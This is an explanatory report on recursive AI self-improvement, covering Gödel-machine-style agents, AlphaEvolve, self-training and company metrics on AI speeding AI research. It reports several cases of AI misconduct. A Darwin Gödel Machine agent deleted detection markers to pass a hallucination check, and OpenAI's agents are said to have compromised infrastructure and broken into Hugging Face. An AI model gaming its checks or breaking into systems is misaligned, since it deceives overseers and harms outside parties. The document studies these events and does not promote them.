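Researchers have built small versions of the self-improvement loop, which give some evidence about whether it speeds up. Most of these systems edit only their scaffold, the ordinary program around a language model. Others improve the code that trains models or change a model's weights, and one has handled the whole second stage of a new model's training. For an intelligence explosion, each improved system would have to be better at making the next improvement as well as score higher, and the gains would have to continue.

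### A machine that changes only what it can prove

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself, and set out its design in *Goedel Machines*. While the machine works on its ordinary task, another part of it searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would serve its goal. *The New AI* explains that the search starts from axioms about the machine's hardware, the computing resources each instruction uses, its initial software and its environment. Another axiom states the goal, which is typically to collect as much reward as possible over the rest of the machine's life. When the search finds a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace even the proof search.

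In theory, this also settles whether the new version is good at making further improvements. A change that raised the immediate reward but made later useful changes much harder could lower the expected total reward, and then the machine couldn't prove that the change was worth making.

The condition is almost impossible to meet in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that gains a tool for running tests. The tool may suit one setup but confuse the agent in another. To prove that it helps, the machine would have to work out in advance how a network with billions of weights will use it on tasks nobody has seen yet. Gödel's theorem also implies that some useful changes may have no proof. A Gödel machine could therefore run forever without changing its own code.

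### Testing changes instead of proving them

Later systems try a change and see whether it works. The Self-Taught Optimizer, from 2023, used one program to improve others and revised that program based on how good the resulting solutions were. This measures skill at improving programs fairly directly. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the tasks in such systems don't always need the same skills as self-improvement. They chose programming tasks for their own system because an agent that edits its own code is also programming.

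The Darwin Gödel Machine works like this:

1. An archive starts with one simple agent, which consists of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that have high scores and few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a child.
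4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it does well enough, it gets more.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, while the first agent had solved 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first agent could only view or overwrite whole files, but its descendants could change single lines. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. A good programmer might have thought of these features, and the final agent was about as good as the best open-source agent that people had designed for SWE-bench.

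Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks, on which the first agent scored 14%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each agent edits only the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

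The version in which the first agent made every edit gained 19 points on SWE-bench. The full system, in which improved agents could do the editing, gained 30, so more than a third of its gain depended on the improved editors. This is evidence that the agents got better at improving agents. Part of their advantage was that they broke things less often. About 51% of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 33% when the first agent did all the editing.

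The archive seems to have mattered at least as much. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only the best version would have discarded them. Another programming agent from the same period, SICA, improved from 17% to 53% without this kind of exploration, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). But SICA used a different selection of SWE-bench tasks, so its score doesn't show that the archive was unnecessary.

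The underlying model stayed the same, and only the scaffold changed. Some of the changes also helped other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final scaffold raised the SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%. The Polyglot scaffold, which had developed around OpenAI's o3-mini, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Much of that scaffold may have made up for weaknesses that only o3-mini had.

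A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees. Progress tapered off quickly when the first agent made every edit. It is not known whether the full system would have kept improving beyond 80 rounds.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed one of its own checks. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from making up the results of tools they hadn't used. A program looked for made-up results using special markers in the agent's log. One agent got a high score without fixing the fault. It removed the markers, which it had been told not to change, so the program could no longer detect the made-up results.

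### Are the children of a good agent good?

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that agents that are better at programming also produce better descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this often isn't true. For example, an agent that scores 45% might have children that score 43% and 44%, while another that scores 40% has children that score 50% and 52%. The second agent is the better parent despite its lower score. Their system therefore estimates an agent's promise from how well its descendants perform.

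*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem from the Huxley work showing that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure for every agent could simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate the value from a few of an agent's descendants, because nobody can know the true value without producing all of them first.

Another successor, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives the agent more evidence to learn from. Before editing itself, the agent can compare its attempts at several tasks or study how an agent from another branch of the family handled the same task. The reported scores on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks are 56.7% for the Huxley system and 78.3% for Mendel. The two systems used different language models, so nobody can tell from the scores how much the method contributed.

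*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a self-improving system got better at improving. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents follow a fixed procedure, written by people, for analysing their failures and deciding what to change. In the new system, agents can rewrite that procedure too. They first practised on two kinds of task, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The agents added a record of each version's scores and a memory for lessons. In one memory entry, an agent noted that its latest change had overcorrected, so that it now accepted 94% of papers, and suggested clearer grounds for rejection.

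The researchers then moved the improvers to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each improver and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader. The best graders had a median accuracy of 63% with the practised improvers and zero with the original one. The difference is less impressive than it sounds, because the starting graders scored zero only because they didn't give their answers in the required format, and an improver could gain a great deal by fixing that. But the practised improvers fixed the format and the original one mostly didn't, so the practised ones had learned something that carried over to a new kind of task.

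The head start nearly disappeared in longer runs. When the improvers were given 200 rounds to edit themselves, those with practice reached 64% and those without reached 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. Practice helped the system get to a good grader sooner, but there is little sign that it led to a better one in the end. The practised improvers also gained almost nothing from four times as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

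Models don't always write useful additions to their own scaffolds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers published between 2024 and 2026, describes a test of "skills", written procedures that an agent can load when it needs them. Skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models made no measurable difference. To try to close this gap, several newer systems have models revise their skills after seeing how well those skills worked.

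### Improving the code behind the next model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, worked on code and hardware that affect the cost of training the next model, which a better scaffold doesn't reduce. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. It found faster *kernels*, the small programs that carry out a chip's most common calculations. It also improved the scheduling of work in Google's data centres and simplified some of the circuits in its AI chips. Chen and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the clearest example so far of AI's output feeding back into AI development.

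The savings were useful but small. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one important kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. The new scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide, which is worth a lot of money to a company of that size. But halving a model's training time would require 69 savings of 1%, each on top of the last.

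AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this was a real loop in which Gemini helped train later versions of itself. But faster training doesn't by itself make a model better at finding the next kernel. Google would have to use the saved time to make Gemini more capable, and one percent more training would hardly change what Gemini could discover.

More recent systems look for better training methods as well as faster code. POISE, which the survey covers, searches for new reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, which could make a successor more capable as well as cheaper. Results from LEVI showed that a better search procedure can make up for a smaller language model. This helps people with small budgets, but it also means that some of the success of such systems comes from the search procedures people built around the model.

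### Models that learn from their own answers

Self-improvement can also change a model's weights, by training the model on text it has written. In a method from 2022 called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning for many problems. Developers keep the solutions that reach the right answer, train the model on them, and repeat. The improved model can then solve some problems it failed before, which provides new training examples. In some later systems, one copy of a model invents problems and another tries to solve them, so people don't have to supply any.

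Like other reinforcement learning, these methods work best where a computer can check the answers, and they are riskier when the model also judges its own work. In "self-rewarding" systems, the same model writes and scores the answers, so both skills can improve together. But the model's errors also affect both. If it confidently treats a false statement as true, it will write that statement and score it highly, and training will then make it more confident in the error.

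Training on its own text can also make a model forget whatever is rare, which researchers call *model collapse*. Suppose one sentence in a thousand in the original training data uses some unusual word, and the model reproduces the word at that rate. If it writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them contains the word. In that case, a successor trained only on those sentences can't learn the word, and neither can any later model in the chain. The same happens to rare facts and unusual styles of writing, so each generation covers less than the last.

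Chen and colleagues conclude that a closed loop degrades, but that no practical system has to be completely closed. Companies can avoid the degradation by mixing in new data from people or the outside world, though nobody has established how much is enough.

Checking answers by computer doesn't prevent every failure. In one study in the survey, a model trained on programming tasks with a reliable automatic check improved at first, then got much worse within the same run, sometimes ending with a score near zero. Another study looked at companies that repeatedly retrain a model on people's preferences. The model kept what it had learned, but the process built up no knowledge of how to run the next round of training better, a problem the researchers called "scientific amnesia".

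### Training a whole successor

No AI can yet produce a complete, improved copy of itself, as Schlak (2026) writes in the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*. Among published work, A-Evolve-Training, one of the systems in the survey, comes closest. It took over the training of a language model with 30 billion weights after the initial training on text. Over several weeks and four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, started the training runs, read the results and decided what to keep, with no human involved. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87.

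Partway through, the system detected that its own test had stopped being useful, because new versions were setting records on it without improving on the outside measure. It then began to count a high score on its own test as a reason to reject a version. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent had exploited a faulty check, so this system's correction for one is an encouraging sign for long unsupervised runs.

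But people had chosen the goal and the range of changes the system could try, and the initial training, which usually takes most of the computing power, was already done. The system also competed in a contest with a clear score. For the process to be recursive, the newly trained model would have to run the next round itself and do it better than the system that trained it.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, told Schlak there was about a 10% chance of a self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. He thinks solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refining. Clune knows the field well, but he also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build such a system. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, is more doubtful. He says people still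 decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and AI isn't good enough at judging whether its own changes worked.

### Every loop needs a good test

Chen and colleagues distinguish between *bounded self-refinement*, in which a system improves against a fixed external test, and *open-ended self-improvement*, in which it also changes the test or the process of improvement itself. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed are about the bounded kind. The Darwin Gödel Machine is bounded because people chose the benchmark and the rules for picking parents. *Hyperagents* goes a little further, since its agents can rewrite how they improve, but they can't change how the system scores them.

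A system in a bounded loop gets better only at what its test measures. Chen and colleagues rank the available tests by reliability. Proof checkers come first, because a correct one never accepts a false proof. Running the program comes second, though a faulty program can pass every test written for it. AI models acting as judges come third, and a model's own confidence in its answer comes last. The researchers' impression of the literature is that self-improvement has been strongest where the tests are most reliable, but they did not measure this, and most of the papers were only months old. AI companies also don't publish all their work, so the survey may have missed the most advanced systems.

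Experiments with no outside test support the pattern. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models revise their own text, the gains usually level off within a few rounds. In another study, models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own answers. Over ten rounds, the amount of new information fell by 55%, and the models ended up mostly rephrasing themselves. A single check against an outside source in the third round got them making progress again.

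If the test limits how far a self-improvement loop can go, a natural next step is to let the system improve the test too. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a successor from 2026, does this by developing agents and their evaluators together. This keeps agents from outgrowing a fixed benchmark, but if the agents and evaluators drift in the same direction, the scores will keep rising while the work gets no better, and only somebody outside the loop could notice.

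Good tests are hardest to find for the decisions that matter most in research, such as which idea deserves months of work. In one benchmark in the survey, twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already assessed. The models were consistently too optimistic about whether the proposals were sound. A system that relied on such judgements to plan its own improvement would use much of its computing power on ideas that a good reviewer would reject.

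## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies now publish figures on how much their own systems contribute to AI research, and almost all of these figures are rising fast. They include the amount of code AI writes, its speed on a set task, and estimates of how much of the research it leads. None of them measures how fast AI as a whole is improving, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion.

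A rise in one measure needn't lead to a rise in the next. Suppose a researcher spends 30% of her week writing code, 30% waiting for experiments, and 40% choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI wrote all her code instantly, its share of the code would be 100%, but she would work only about 1.4 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.7). Her colleagues would speed up too, so they might all wait longer for the same chips. And if the extra experiments tested poor ideas, AI wouldn't improve any faster.

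### Code written by AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. People probably typed less than 20% of the May code, because the rest includes lines that ordinary programs generated and any of Claude's lines that Anthropic couldn't trace.

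People can still be involved in the work when AI writes most of the code. According to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview of self-improvement research on a Chinese technology site, AI writes over 75% of Google's production code. It also reports that only 11.9% of pull requests, the bundles of changes programmers submit for approval, involved little human interaction.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. Without Claude, the company would probably have put up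 with the errors, so the fixes didn't save four years of research time.

Somebody also has to check all this code, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. It now has Claude review every change as well. The company tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

### Speed on set tasks

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

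The possible gain in this test depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real training speed-up. When AlphaEvolve improved code that Google used to train Gemini, it cut the training time by 1%. Anthropic's test does show that Claude has become far better than people at this kind of work, in which someone else has set the goal and a computer can measure success.

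OpenAI's RSI Index is a broader set of tests that includes repairing research systems, speeding up code for chips and helping to improve another model. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI hasn't published all the tasks or how it weights them, so a score of 57.9% doesn't mean AI is 57.9% of the way to recursive self-improvement.

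Claude has also done well on a less tightly defined problem, whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 points, a method that reached 70 would close half the gap. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, so it contributed much less to the next Claude than the near-perfect score might suggest.

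### How much of the research does AI lead?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this is AL4 on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). More than 90% of the work was at AL4 or AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and none was at AL5.

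The share had risen from under 1% in February, according to Mint, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* gives a starting figure of 1% in March. Anthropic calculated the share from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models did the rating. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which could let them check the figure.

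Even if the figure were correct, it would be hard to tell from it how much AI speeds up research. If people at a company completed 100 pieces of work and AI added 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted, AI would lead 26% of the total, but people would be doing as much as before. The share also doesn't show which work AI leads, and some work matters more than other work, as choosing the design of the next model does compared with checking whether a training run has crashed.

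OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the term as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The term doesn't mean that the system works unsupervised for days, and over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the *successful* tasks of four to eight hours.

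By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff. That figure counts only running time, and an agent can spend eight hours on something a person would finish in one, or on nothing useful. Only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

OpenAI's agents have since needed less help. A November update, also called *Research acceleration*, estimates that they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 13% in March. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers handing over different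 tasks.

The most telling part of the November update is where researchers said the ideas behind two of OpenAI's models came from. Those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said their own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are a few people's recollections, but contributing ideas to a successor is closer to recursive self-improvement than writing any amount of routine code.

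### What happened when AI ran a whole project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do research without a score to aim for. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and internet access. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, which the people who wrote the original paper then reviewed.

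The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those the original researchers took, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

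The agents had other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the problems that human reviewers later raised. In dozens of rounds, none of the AI reviews recommended acceptance. But the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment. More rounds of criticism would therefore have helped little unless the agents had also become better at abandoning a bad approach.

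The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, had previously argued that AI's effects would be gradual. Two papers are also far too few to estimate a success rate. Still, when the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, nearly all the same failures appeared. Companies have released stronger models since, so the study is better evidence of what was hard for agents in mid-2026 than of what they can't do now.

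Some AI-written papers have passed anonymous peer review, but this is limited evidence against these results. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted ones would have failed a second time. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would produce at least one acceptance 88% of the time.

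Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, judged each answer against the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Since the researchers had chosen badly at all of these moments, beating them was fairly easy. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

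### Do researchers know how much faster they are?

In March 2026, staff on Anthropic's research teams estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as METR found in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

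That trial used the tools of early 2025, and its result no longer describes current ones. METR's later work suggested a modest speed-up, although the margin of error included no effect. By then, some developers were refusing to do certain tasks without AI. If they left the tasks on which AI helped most out of the study, the measured speed-up would be too small. The first trial is still useful for showing how far people misjudged their own speed. Anthropic cites METR's research as one reason to think that the true gain among its staff was somewhat below fourfold.

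In a survey at OpenAI, researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. If a team's output were proportional to its size, six people with agents would get as much done as ten without, a gain of about 1.7 times per person. When asked separately about compute, they said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's supply. Both answers are guesses about an imaginary trade, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues. Even so, a gain of 1.7 times would be valuable but far short of an intelligence explosion.

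OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in November, according to *2027* on the personal blog therandomarchivist. To get that rating, a model must help researchers about as much as if each had gained a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to such an engineer with a 2024 model. A model could meet this standard while people still had nearly all the important ideas.

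### Has overall progress accelerated?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress attributable to AI. This is much more direct evidence of whether AI is speeding up research than the share of code or research that Claude handles. But it doesn't rule out a smaller speedup, such as research becoming 50% faster.

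Epoch AI's capability index, the broadest public measure, doesn't show a clear acceleration in 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and one model a little above that trend isn't good evidence of an acceleration.

AI progress did speed up earlier. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Epoch AI believes a faster trend began in early 2024. AI research agents can't have caused that, because Claude was still writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code a year later. In spring 2026, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

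AI could be contributing even if the index is steady. If improvements keep getting harder to find, AI may be supplying the extra effort needed to keep the pace constant. Companies have also been adding staff and chips, which makes AI's contribution harder to isolate. In Cunningham and colleagues' economic model, AI can add to its own progress without the feedback being strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

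OpenAI has published a different measure, on which progress did accelerate. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, for text the models hadn't trained on. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for recent models.

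The loss fell much faster in 2026. But OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By*. Pachocki expects automation to matter more soon, and thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in this stage of training could come as early as 2027. He bases this partly on mathematics, where one upgraded model suddenly began to answer long-standing questions. But mathematical proofs are much easier to check than new training methods, which may need a large training run before anyone knows whether they work.

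The loss also reflects only the initial training on text. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models still improved enormously in those years because companies trained them to reason and use tools, so a falling loss doesn't by itself show that overall progress is faster. Even so, thezvi thinks the new figures should make people more confident that AI's abilities are improving at an increasing rate.

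Ramez Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's research tasks. He says the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the leading forecasts implied. Those forecasts included *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid self-improvement, and extensions of METR's time-horizon chart.

The gap is good evidence against those forecasts, but weaker evidence about the pace of research. Four months is a short time, and researchers may hand over vaguer tasks as they come to trust the agents, which would hold the success rate down. Agents could also speed up research without managing longer tasks, if each researcher ran more of them at once. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers were running 11 times as much agent work in October as in May. TechRadar notes, however, that such increases in activity don't establish that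 science is progressing faster.

People with access to unpublished evidence take the possibility of an explosion seriously. In late September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on how near one might be. Some of their extrapolations, which they describe as tentative, suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that last months. Agents would first have to get much better at changing course, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to do within six days.

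### What the pauses did

Companies can also slow the process down deliberately, which makes its pace harder to measure. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In early September, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

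Restricting one model doesn't necessarily reduce total research. On 7 August OpenAI tightened security for Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but OpenAI found that other models took up about 85% of the difference. Slower progress on a company's best model may therefore reflect the company's security rules rather than a limit on what AI can contribute. In November Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

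### Which result would show that the loop is closing?

The clearest sign that AI is speeding up AI research would be a company's training methods improving faster with each new model while its staff and chips stayed the same. Suppose the company took nine months to halve the compute needed for a given level of ability, then seven months to halve it again, then five. If only the AI doing the research had changed, the feedback from better AI to faster research would be strong enough to accelerate progress. Companies keep hiring people and buying chips, so we can't tell from their ordinary results whether this is happening.

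A company could come close by randomly assigning research teams to use either its newest model or one from a year earlier, with the same number of people and the same chips for each team. After six months, it would compare how much each group had improved the company's training methods, using tests that none of the teams had seen. Researchers would probably accept an older model more readily than no AI, which would avoid some of the trouble METR had.

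One such experiment could show that better AI speeds up research. To show that the process is self-reinforcing, the company would have to use the resulting methods to train a successor, then repeat the experiment with it and see whether the advantage grew. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wen, 2026) concludes that published studies have so far shown lasting gains and, in limited settings, better ways of producing further gains, but not reliable acceleration.

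The experiment would take more than a year, and AISI's *Technical primer* warns that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure abilities and test safeguards. Weaker signs might appear sooner, such as researchers crediting AI with most of the central ideas in a new model, or reviewers accepting agents' papers in repeated tests like Kirgis and colleagues'. But if AI's share of research rose from 26% to 80% and teams with newer models still made no more progress than teams with older ones, improvements in AI would not be speeding up research.
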